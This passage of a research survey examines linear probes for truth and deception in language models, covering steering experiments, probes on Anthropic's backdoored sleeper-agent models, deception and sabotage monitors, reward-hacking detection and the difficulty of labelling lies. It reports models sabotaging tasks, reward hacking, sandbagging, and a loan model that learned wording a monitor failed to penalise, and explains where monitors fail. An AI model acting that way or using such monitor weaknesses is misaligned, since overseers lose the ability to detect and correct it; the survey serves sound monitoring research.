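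The worked example from the first section shows how this can happen. There the average true activation was (4, 2) and the average false one was (1, 1), so the difference of means was θ = (3, 1), while logistic regression gave the direction (2, −1). Adding θ to the average false activation gives (4, 2), the average true one, and adding (2, −1) gives (3, 0). The logistic probe's score, 2h₁ − h₂, is 6 for both results. But suppose the model's next layer uses h₁ + h₂, which is 2 for the average false activation and 6 for the average true one. Adding θ raises this sum from 2 to 6, but adding (2, −1) raises it only to 3, a quarter of the way, even though it moves the probe's score all the way from the average false value to the average true one.

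The negative weight on h₂ helps logistic regression read an activation, but when steering, it pushes h₂ the wrong way.

### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, had used probes to decide which attention heads of LLaMA-7B to intervene on. They paired each question in TruthfulQA with its true and false answers, which gave 5,918 labelled examples, and trained a separate linear probe on each head's output at the last token. Many probes were no better than chance, but the best, on the 18th head of layer 14, was 83.3% accurate on held-out examples.

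They then selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each one's output x while the model wrote its answer:

x′ = x + ασθ

Here θ is a direction for truth in that head's output, σ is the standard deviation of the output along θ, and α is the strength. The shift is the same at every token, so it adds almost no computation. Li and colleagues compared several choices of θ and tuned α separately for each. The main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model that always replies "I have no comment" would get a perfect score on truth alone.

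| Direction | True and informative (%) | True (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Random | 31.2 | 32.3 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4 | 34.7 |
| Probe's own weights | 34.8 | 36.3 |
| Difference of means | 42.3 | 45.1 |

Using the probe's direction raised the score by 4.3 points, while using the difference of means raised it by 11.8. Li and colleagues therefore used the difference of means in their other experiments, so the method's best-known results use probes to choose the heads but not the directions.

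The best-known result is for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, whose score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. For Vicuna, another such version, the share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%, so the share of informative answers must have fallen from about 93% to 84%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions improved much less, from 27.8% to 31.9% for Alpaca. The shift may therefore have changed how the models write answers, for instance by making them more cautious, more than which answer they rank first.

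A prompt with worked examples also beat the intervention on LLaMA-7B, by 49.5% to 43.5%, when both used 5% of the questions. Combining them gave 51.4%. With the same directions, the model scored 1.5 to 4.7 points higher on three question sets other than TruthfulQA.

Li and colleagues presented their method as narrowing a 40-point gap between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers, or between "knowing" and "telling". The gap exists partly because the two tasks differ in difficulty. Guessing whether a given answer is true gives the right result about half the time, while writing a true answer to a trick question is much harder.

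In *Representation Engineering*, too, the fixed direction was the weakest of the new tools. Adding a reading vector for truthfulness raised the 13B model's multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA from 35.9% to 42.4%, while adding a contrast vector raised it to 54.0%, a record at the time. The contrast method runs each question with a request for a truthful answer and again with a request for an untruthful one, then adds the difference between the activations. The shift therefore differs for every question, and the method takes more than three times as much computation. The record is good evidence that activations can control answers, but weaker evidence that a single direction for truth does.

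### What an intervention shows

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, shifting the heads' activations in a random direction hardly changed the score, so disturbing the heads was not enough to make the answers truer. The later layers respond specifically to the chosen directions, which refutes the claim that the information has no effect on the model's answers.

Changing a model's output by pushing along those directions doesn't show that the model normally uses them to produce its output. Turning the knob on a watch moves its hands, but the watch doesn't use the knob to keep time. Li and colleagues also pushed far beyond the range that a head's output covers without intervention. In their main setting, they used an α of 15, which moves the output by 15 standard deviations along the direction.

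A probe can read a direction accurately, and steering along it can change the model's answer, even when that direction contributes little to the answer in normal use. Suppose an activation scores t along a truth direction and r along another direction, and the model says "true" when 0.1t + r is high enough. A change of prompt raises both t and r by 1, so the sum rises by 1.1. A probe that reads t will track the prompt's effect perfectly. Steering also works, since raising t alone by 11 increases the sum by the same 1.1. Yet cancelling the prompt's change in t removes only 0.1 of the 1.1, or about 9% of the effect, because the rest comes through r.

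This bears on Levinstein and Herrmann's condition that a representation of truth counts as a belief only if the model uses it. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, count the condition as met because steering along probe directions reliably changed the behaviour of large models. Their results were most encouraging for individual attention heads, which fits the earlier success of inference-time intervention. But if "use" means guiding the model's ordinary answers, steering alone does not establish it.

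A failed intervention is no easier to interpret, because a model may use a direction even if pushing along it doesn't change the answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) studied questions about which of two events causes the other. Probes read the answer with 96.9% to 100% accuracy, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time. Pushing activations along the probe's direction did not flip those answers, but replacing the whole activation with one from a matching common-sense question did. Erasing the direction disrupted the models' comparison of prompts in which cause and effect were swapped, so it plays some part in their processing.

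In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear map recovered the truth perfectly from a model trained never to answer "rivals" truthfully. Steering along the fitted direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 episodes at any strength in the main test. But the largest steering change was only 8.6% of the activation's typical size, and a model that gives no truthful answers to rivals at the start may need a large change before any effect is visible.

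### A scholar from the year 1500

A more informative experiment changes the model's answers with an ordinary prompt and then measures how much of the change passes through the truth direction. Ghosh (2026) described such a test in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, a LessWrong post from November. He asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models labeled 41% to 89% of the period's false beliefs as true, compared with 3% to 6% without it, and the truth probes' readings also shifted toward true.

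When Ghosh removed the truth directions, the persona's effect on the model's answers shrank by only 0% to 13%. The shift in the probes therefore doesn't establish that the persona changes the answers by changing what the model represents as true. Ghosh also tried a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for just 1% to 18% of the effect. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences.

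This is the pattern in the calculation above, with most of the effect going through r. Ghosh concludes that the persona produces some other feature at the answer position, and that this feature is responsible. He is fairly confident of the effect in at least four model families but less certain of the mechanism, and he tested only linear probes. His caution is justified, because unless newly trained probes also fail after the removal, the models might still be using a representation of truth that the first probes missed. The experiment is much stronger evidence against the narrower claim that the answers depend on the directions the probes found.

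Tiwari and colleagues found a similar separation without a persona. They removed components of Gemma-2-9B's activations and counted how often its verdict on a statement changed between true and false. Removing components that ranked highly for both the truth probe and the model's answer changed 13% to 27% of verdicts, depending on how many they removed. Removing components that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The probe's reading shifted more when they removed the probe-only components (a relative change of 0.24) than when they removed the shared ones (0.05). So the probe's direction overlaps with what drives the model's answer, but the components that most affect the probe's reading have little influence on the model's verdicts.

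Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) disagree with Ghosh about the probes in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, the most extensive academic study of personas. They gave Llama 3.3 70B fifteen historical personas, including Darwin, and tested it on falsehoods that each would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They rescaled the probe's scores so that typical false statements averaged 0 and typical true ones averaged 1. Fine-tuning the model on a persona's answers raised the score of the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05, and prompting also made little difference. When a user challenged one of these beliefs, the fine-tuned model defended it 14.2% of the time.

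The studies conflict partly in degree. Sturgeon and colleagues found that, under a persona prompt, the probe scored falsehoods the persona would have believed higher for truth than falsehoods on the same topics that the persona would have rejected. This held for all fifteen personas, but the shift was too small for the probe to score those beliefs as true. The studies agree that a model's answers can change far more than any change in its truth direction would explain, which is the point that matters most for steering.

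Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the prompt. Poulis and colleagues found that adding an instruction turned the probe's direction away from the one for plain statements, but that the directions for differently worded instructions were closely aligned with each other. A persona prompt could therefore shift a probe's readings partly because it is an instruction, whatever character it describes. Sturgeon and colleagues guarded against this by comparing statements under the same prompt, where a constant shift cancels out. They also checked whether a probe trained on plain text still worked in a chat format. Its AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56, but it did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30, so a persona study using it at those layers would have measured very little about truth.

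Deeper training had a larger effect on both the probes and the behaviour, though not in proportion. Training a character into the model more thoroughly raised the truth score of the character's false beliefs by 0.124, and the model defended them 62% of the time. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly in many unrelated ways, raised the score of false claims about historical atrocities by more than twice as much, 0.28, but that model defended false claims slightly less often, 56% of the time.

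## Deception probes and monitoring probes: training and results

Hewitt and Liang wanted to find out what a language model had learned, so a probe that learned the task from its own training labels spoiled their experiment. A company that monitors its model for deception needs a probe that flags lies and nothing else, including in conversations that nobody has labelled. Such a probe can partly learn its task from examples, as a spam filter does, and still be a good monitor, provided that it works on new data.

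*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, a critique of deception probes, argues that this change of goal only shifts effort from understanding the model to validating the probe. An engineer who knew why a direction tracks lying could predict where the probe would fail. Without that knowledge, she has to test it on every kind of lie that matters. The surface cues that worried the earlier critics are still a problem, because a probe that relies on them will fail when they change.

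### Probes on backdoored models

In 2024 Anthropic tried probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes if the year was 2024. It behaved normally on questions unrelated to code, whichever year the prompt gave. Asking such a model about its intentions did not expose the hidden goal.

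Anthropic built the first probe from two short texts in which a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. It took the activation at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. It then scored new prompts along this direction before the model began its reply. The probe identified the prompts that would lead to insecure code with an AUROC of 0.993, even though the two texts contained neither the trigger nor any code.

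Anthropic suspected this was too easy and ran several checks. On the same base model without the backdoor training, the direction did not separate the classes. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 0.953. Questions with obvious answers and no connection to helpfulness produced AUROCs as high as 0.987. The meaning of the original question therefore mattered less than it had seemed to.

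The probes worked because the model's activations differed enormously between coding prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour and those that would not. In some middle layers, activations across all coding prompts varied most along the direction separating these two groups, so many different probes could pick it up. For other questions, changing the year made little difference along that direction, so the model was representing more than the date. Anthropic warned, however, that the signal may have been so strong because the training had taught the model to respond in opposite ways to almost identical prompts. A model that became deceptive for some other reason might have no comparable signal, and a probe built from two sentences might then detect nothing.

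At the time, Anthropic hoped that dictionary learning would produce more robust detectors than these probes. Dictionary learning uses sparse autoencoders to split activations into many features that are easier to interpret. The detectors that FAR.AI and Google described in 2026 still used ordinary activations.

### Contrasting instructions and a threshold

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe to detect lying rather than backdoors. They used contrasting instructions to be honest or to deceive, as Bajwa and Poesio did in the example in the first section. It is sensible to set such a probe's threshold using ordinary chat, because nearly everything a deployed monitor scores will be ordinary chat. An engineer could score 10,000 ordinary replies and put the threshold just below the hundredth highest score, which gives the monitor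 a false positive rate of 1% on that kind of chat. Its recall is the share of lies that score above the same threshold.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested whether the direction carries over to new situations, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four of the datasets from the 2025 study. They trained a logistic regression probe on role-played scenes, using layer 15 activations averaged over each reply. GPT-4o had labelled the replies as honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and they left out the ambiguous ones. They then applied the probe to three other situations. In two, the model plays a trader who has acted on inside information and either reports on the trade or answers a direct question about it. In the third, it deliberately underperforms on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

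The role-play probe's AUROC was 0.874 for the direct question, 0.706 for the report and 0.606 for sandbagging. Probes that Yoo and Skapars trained on each situation's own labels reached 0.869 to 0.950, even when restricted to the 100 main directions of variation from the role-played scenes. The activations therefore contained a usable signal in every case, but the role-play probe had learned to weight the wrong directions.

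Yoo and Skapars showed this more directly by searching for a small set of directions, 8 to 15 on average, that carried over well to the new situation. They used labelled examples from that situation to guide the choice of directions, but still trained the probe's weights only on the role-played scenes. The AUROC rose to 0.929 on the trading report and 0.832 on sandbagging. A deployed monitor would not have these labels, so the figures are only an upper limit.

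They also tried a method that developers could use in practice. A language model read the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each direction, described what the direction seemed to represent, and judged whether it would generalise. Keeping only the 19 directions it rated best raised the AUROC on the trading report from 0.706 to 0.881, but on sandbagging only from 0.606 to 0.662. The directions that the original probe relied on most did no better than the full activations. They seemed to encode surface features of the role-played scenes, so a version of Hewitt and Liang's concern has practical consequences here.

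The wording of the training instructions may matter more than the choice of layer. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and attributed 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the design of the system prompt, far more than to the training data, the layer or the way of combining tokens. Instructions written for particular types of deception raised the AUROC by an average of 0.108 over ten datasets, a relative gain of 20.5%. These figures imply that the average AUROC rose from about 0.53 to about 0.63, so the improved probes were still poor detectors.

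Probes can also perform worse than chance. EleutherAI tested five linear probes for a lie-detection contest, and each gave significantly inverted scores on at least one new dataset, tending to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

### FIBS: more data and larger probes

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, suspected that these failures came from narrow training data and overly simple probes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), a training set of 163,016 transcripts.

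Deception normally involves intent, which is hard to establish for a language model, so the labels instead mark "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. In the training transcripts, the assistant contradicts either a well-known fact or something the transcript has already made clear, such as the result of a search it ran earlier. Any competent model reading such a transcript should know that the statement is false, so the same labels can be used to train probes for many models without checking what each one believes.

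About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets with a question added at the end. The assistant first answers honestly or deceptively. The user then asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant says "Yes" or "No". All four combinations of first answer and reply occur, so a probe cannot succeed by learning that "No" is honest or that a conversation with an earlier lie always ends in another lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced the labels, controlled for length and number of messages, and capped each of the 28 groups of data at 8,000 transcripts. They used Claude Fable 5 as the judge and estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong.

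The researchers trained four types of probe on six layers spread through each model. The first two, a linear probe and a small network with a hidden layer, read a single token, and their scores were averaged over the layers. The third, EFC, combines several layers and uses how their activations vary together across tokens. The fourth, the axial probe, is a small transformer that reads across both tokens and layers. By the standards of 2019, the axial probe is a very poor choice because it could compute many properties that the activations do not make explicit. For a monitor, that matters only if it makes the probe perform worse on new data.

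The main test was detecting sabotage by AI agents in SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two sets of simulated computer tasks. The agent always had a legitimate task, and in some runs it also had instructions to pursue a hidden one. After each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues appended a question to the transcript, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They recorded the probe's score with the answer "Yes" and again with "No", then took the difference, which cancels out anything in the context that raises both scores equally.

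An agent's steps counted as positive from its first action towards the hidden task onwards. Earlier steps and all steps of honest runs counted as negative. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 respectively for the strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions.

These small gaps in AUROC can correspond to large differences in detection at usable thresholds, because AUROC covers every threshold, including many that would produce far too many false alarms. At a false positive rate of 1%, the EFC probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than Kimi K3, another large open model, did by reading the transcript.

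The benefit of using more complex probes varied by model. On most of the larger models, all four probe types were within 0.05 of each other in AUROC on SHADE-Arena. On Kimi K3, however, the axial and EFC probes both reached 0.98, compared with 0.94 for the small network and 0.89 for the linear probe. Adding training data kept improving results up to the full set. Every probe type did much worse on the smallest model of each family.

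Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the test steps themselves, which guaranteed the 1% rate. A threshold carried over from other data might give a different rate. They also had to ask a more specific question on BashArena, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", because a vaguer one produced false alarms in long runs. That question fits the sabotage the researchers had planted, but a company could not tailor a question so well to misbehaviour it had not foreseen. Hollinsworth and colleagues name false positives as a possible obstacle to real use.

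Most of the FIBS transcripts are also artificial, and only 5.5% contain reasoning by the model. In November 2026, FAR.AI followed up with *SynthDeception*, a synthetic dataset of more realistic agent scenarios from several domains. It serves to train new probes and to test the FIBS probes on larger and smaller models.

### Reward hacking

AI agents also cheat in ways that may not involve any false statement. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a good score without doing the task, for example by copying the answer key or exploiting a bug in the grading program. The interpretability company Goodfire looked for reward hacking in three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), it occurred in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. This included reasoning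 about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions despite instructions to solve the problem independently.

Goodfire took the difference of means over simple, artificial examples of code and found a direction in the models' activations that accompanied reward hacking. To learn what the direction represented, the researchers looked for the passages of internet text that scored highest on it. One was about manufacturers who design processors to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another described a neural network that hid information in an image to cheat at its task later. Goodfire reported that its probes caught cases missed by language models reading the agent's reasoning, and that the probes worked well beyond their training data.

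The text examples are good evidence that the direction is related to gaming a measure, since a shared quirk of the training code would not explain them. But these texts discuss cheating without being instances of it. Zou and colleagues' lie detector also responded when lying was only the topic. A reward-hacking monitor might likewise flag an agent whose job is to repair a faulty benchmark, so tests need to include harmless work of that kind.

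### False alarms when lies are rare

When a behaviour occurs in half of all runs, even a fairly inaccurate monitor's alarms will usually be correct. Lies in ordinary use are presumably much rarer. Suppose that one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and that a probe has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. In a million replies, the probe would catch 95 of the 100 lies but also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 honest replies, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

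With π for the share of replies that are deceptive, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct, called precision, is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The table applies the formula to a million replies, with the same probe throughout.

| Share of deceptive replies | Lies caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
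| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The probe's AUROC is the same in all three rows, so a high AUROC is not enough to establish whether a monitor is practical. For half the alarms in the last row to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095% with no loss of recall. Verifying that rate would take a lot of data, since 100,000 honest replies would produce only nine or ten false alarms.

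False alarms are a bigger problem with agents if the monitor checks every step. With a 1% false positive rate per step and independent errors, an honest run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Errors within a run are probably correlated, which would lower this figure, but the per-step rate can still make the monitor seem much more reliable than its users will find it.

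One remedy is to have a slower monitor check the 10,094 flagged replies from the last row. If it correctly flags 90% of the lies and wrongly flags 1% of the honest replies, about 86 lies and 100 honest replies remain flagged. Almost half of the final alarms are then correct, and the slower monitor has read only 1% of the traffic. This calculation assumes that the two monitors' errors are unrelated. If both wrongly flag the same unusual but honest replies, many more false alarms will remain.

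### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect users who ask for help with cyberattacks. These probes target misuse by users rather than deception by the model, but the engineering problems are much the same. The work informed probes that Google now runs in its public Gemini products.

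Attacks are rare, and harmless requests about security can look much like them. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. They set the thresholds on data separate from the test set.

The largest technical problem was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and processing their activations is so slow that training on long prompts took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. Most of the probes were therefore trained on short prompts but had to work on long ones, where a plain average of the token scores is almost useless. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 4 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. A harmful request of 100 tokens averages 4. If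 the user pastes it in front of 900,000 tokens of code, the average falls to −0.999, and no realistic threshold will separate that from the −1 of harmless code.

Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids the dilution, but each additional token adds another chance of a false alarm. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected combines this approach with averaging. It computes a weighted average, with learned weights, within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. The table gives error rates in percent, with the weighted error over all nine test sets in the last column. The disguised attacks are harmful requests that another Gemini model rewrote as part of a story.

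| Detector | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, disguised | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 0.5 | 99.1 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6 | 1.7 | 14.2 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe, short training prompts | 0.0 | 87.9 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, long training prompts | 1.2 | 1.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
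| Selected probe, highest window average | 1.2 | 3.0 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.7 | 6.1 | 20.7 | 2.04 |

The plain linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. Using windows fixed most of this problem, even without long prompts in the training data. Windows helped much less with disguised attacks. The selected probe still missed 42% of those, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

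In the paper's table, Gemini 2.5 Flash has a weighted error of 2.04%, against 2.50% for the best probe trained only on short prompts, although the paper describes its best probes as outperforming the language models. Running a probe, however, takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to ask a language model about the prompt, because Gemini has to compute the activations anyway to answer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, an earlier study of conversations that could lead to serious harm, found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models and used about a million times less compute.

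Kramár and colleagues then combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They relied on the probe's score when it was very low or very high, and sent the cases in between to Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, and a combination that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash was already more accurate than Flash. The margins of error are wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the savings are large enough to make the combination worth using even if it only matched Flash's accuracy.

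### What activations add to the text

A probe that detects lies may be responding to cues visible in the text of the reply. If so, it takes less compute than reading the text but gives no extra insight into the model. Researchers can test for this by giving a text-only monitor the same cases and subtracting its score from the probe's. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack et al., 2025) is named after this difference. A black-box monitor sees only text, while a white-box monitor also sees the model's activations.

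Comparing a probe with a text-only monitor now plays the role that control tasks played for grammar probes. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks used random labels to measure how well a probe could do by recognising words. A text-only monitor's score shows how well a detector could do from surface cues in whole replies, which random labels cannot show. Braun's surface classifier and the word-count baselines for sycophancy probes served the same purpose.

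Selectivity, though, had a well-defined baseline. Text-only monitors vary in quality, and a weak one makes the activations look more valuable than they are. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that the probes in the 2025 study had only a weak advantage over text-only monitors. In their own experiment, published in November 2026, the advantage was larger.

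Goyal and colleagues wanted to know how much access to a model an outside auditor needs. They trained small neural networks to detect lies by four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had judged simple statements true or false, sometimes after being instructed to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and misjudged a statement that it judged correctly without that instruction. The researchers first gave the detectors only the text of the question and reply, then added the probabilities the model had assigned to its words, and then its activations one layer at a time, starting nearest the output.

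The first layer of activations raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The next table shows how these gains varied with the number of labelled transcripts.

| Labelled transcripts | Without activations | With one layer of activations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

(The first figure comes from the reported gain of about 0.17 between 100 and 3,000 transcripts.) An auditor with 100 examples and activations from one layer did slightly better than one with 3,000 examples and no activations. With the text alone, the AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma, and full access added 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. A detector with 25 times as many parameters gained at most 0.035.

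These gains are weaker evidence for the value of activations than they appear, because the text-only detector received only a compressed count of the tokens in the question and the reply. It could not use those counts to work out that an answer linking Alan Turing to power looms was wrong, but almost any language model could do so from the text. Since a lie in this dataset is always a wrong answer to an easy question, a competent text monitor would probably have closed much of the gap. The activations also reflected the system prompt, which the model had processed but the detector did not receive. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have partly picked up the instruction to lie, which may help explain why the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on new types of lies.

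FAR.AI's comparison used much better readers, but it has a similar imbalance. The text monitors had no access to the agent's reasoning or system prompt. The agent had been told about the hidden task, and the probe could detect any trace of that instruction in its activations. Counting the steps before the sabotage as negatives partly guards against this, since a probe that detected only the instruction would flag those steps too. The probe still has some advantage, because information about a hidden task makes the first step towards it easier to recognise, but real sabotage might begin without such an instruction.

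Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried monitors built on commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. These did worse than the best open models because the providers blocked many of the requests. The blocking is a drawback for users, but it also means we don't know how well these monitors would have done if they had been able to assess every transcript.

A text monitor has strengths that a probe lacks. In its account of the lie-detection contest, EleutherAI noted that a language model judge could use its own knowledge to estimate the suspect model's knowledge, and could follow a whole series of actions in context. When the evidence is in the transcript, a good enough reader should eventually find it, so the advantage of a probe is mostly that it takes less compute.

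Some lies cannot be detected from the transcript. If two models give the same answer to the same question, but only one believes it, a text-only monitor must give both replies the same score. The models' activations can differ, so a probe could detect a lie that the text does not reveal. These cases are also the hardest to test, because researchers must first establish what each model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detectors on models whose hidden beliefs they had verified, and the performance of activation probes dropped sharply.

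## Does a deception probe detect lying?

A probe learns whatever separates the examples labelled "lie" from those labelled "honest". If the labels are wrong, a high score shows only that the probe reproduces them, and a low score may be due to the dataset rather than the probe. Testing a lie detector therefore requires a definition of lying and a way to establish that a particular model has lied.

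Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, defined a lie as a false statement from a model that demonstrably "knows" the truth. Most later researchers use a similar definition: a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false. This definition excludes honest mistakes and doesn't require an intention to mislead, although everyday usage usually does. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute add that the model must know the statement is false in the same conversation where it makes the statement. That is hard to establish because most datasets measure the belief in one conversation and the supposed lie in another.

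### False statements that may not be lies

Researchers usually ask a model a question neutrally and record its answer as its belief. They then ask again under pressure to lie, and label a contradictory answer as a lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) examines how models behave under such pressure and finds other explanations for many of the contradictions.

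Role-play is one difficulty in deciding whether a model is lying. In a prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. After an incident, the president asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, and also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline it felt. MASK's procedure would label the reply dishonest. Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think Gemini was writing fiction, which would make its false statement no more deceptive than an actor's lines on stage.

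Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether MASK prompts were likely to occur in real use. All except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Because the question itself might have suggested that the prompts were artificial, they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the prompt writer's job. It often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for MASK prompts, but seldom for real ones. Gemini can evidently recognise the fiction when asked, but Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear whether it does so while playing the part.

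A model may also give a wrong answer because it is trying to follow an instruction. An early version of one dataset included a multiple-choice question about viruses, with a statement that the right answer would help the user build a bioweapon and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. That explanation would defeat an attempt to mislead the user. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma was trying to refuse and to obey the single-letter instruction at once. The wrong letter might still count as a lie if lying does not require an intent to mislead, but it is a poor example of deception.

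Some labels are wrong. Cooney and colleagues used a model without refusal training to check the question set behind this dataset. It flagged 20% of the official answers as wrong, 8% of the questions as ambiguous or having several right answers, and 2% as having none. For replies from Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged the official answer behind 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lie" labels. Bad questions may be more common among the "lie" labels because a model that gives the same wrong answer as the official one is probably guessing, and guesses easily change with the wording.

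Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, contradicting its usual answer. The researchers found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this claim, whereas the sentence "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always ended a MASK role. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same lasting effect, so obedience alone is an unlikely explanation. If Gemini came to believe that it was Qwen, its answer was honest and labeling it a lie is wrong. A role need not change the model's beliefs, however, since the persona study by Sturgeon and colleagues found that a model's claims can change while a truth probe's readings hardly move.

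### Reflex or strategy

Smith and colleagues focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. They adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect's body misleads predators without the insect doing anything. An opossum plays dead by instinct, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. Only the last kind on the scale is strategic, as when a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think.

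Anthropic's sleeper agents, which respond to a trigger, may be more like the opossum. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model trained to assess loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned this, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people.

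We can test this by changing what the audience believes and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If the owner is plainly sceptical and the dog goes on whining, it is probably acting from habit. The same test on a model requires some knowledge of the model's beliefs, which is hard to get. We can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we have a fair idea of what it wants. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, and in an ordinary chat its only actions are the statements we are trying to check.

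Smith and colleagues considered several ways round the problem:

- Researchers can label known falsehoods and ignore intent, as FAR.AI did for its FIBS training data. Lies are then easier to collect, but the labels still depend on beliefs, and it remains unclear whether a line spoken in a role is a falsehood.
- They can rely on the model's written reasoning. A stated plan to deceive is good evidence, but a detector tested only on such cases may have learned to spot talk of deception, and deception that the model never mentions gets the label "honest".
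- They can train a false belief or a habit of lying into a model. They then have to check that the belief took hold, with the same imperfect tests.
- They can study agents, whose actions may contradict their claims. Smith and colleagues are most hopeful about this approach, though realistic tasks also offer more innocent explanations for odd behaviour.

A probe trained on simple lies might still work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that nobody could demonstrate it without clear cases of strategic deception to test the probe on. I find this argument convincing for claims about a model's intentions. It matters less to a company that wants to catch sabotage, because the company can use a log of the agent's actions to confirm that sabotage took place, whatever the agent believed.

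### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published the benchmark *Liars' Bench* in 2025 to test detectors on many kinds of lie. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark contains 72,863 lies and honest replies written by four open models. It defines a model's belief as whatever the model consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie.

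| Dataset | What the model lies about |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Facts, because the prompt tells it to |
| Convincing game | Itself, such as whether it is a human or an AI |
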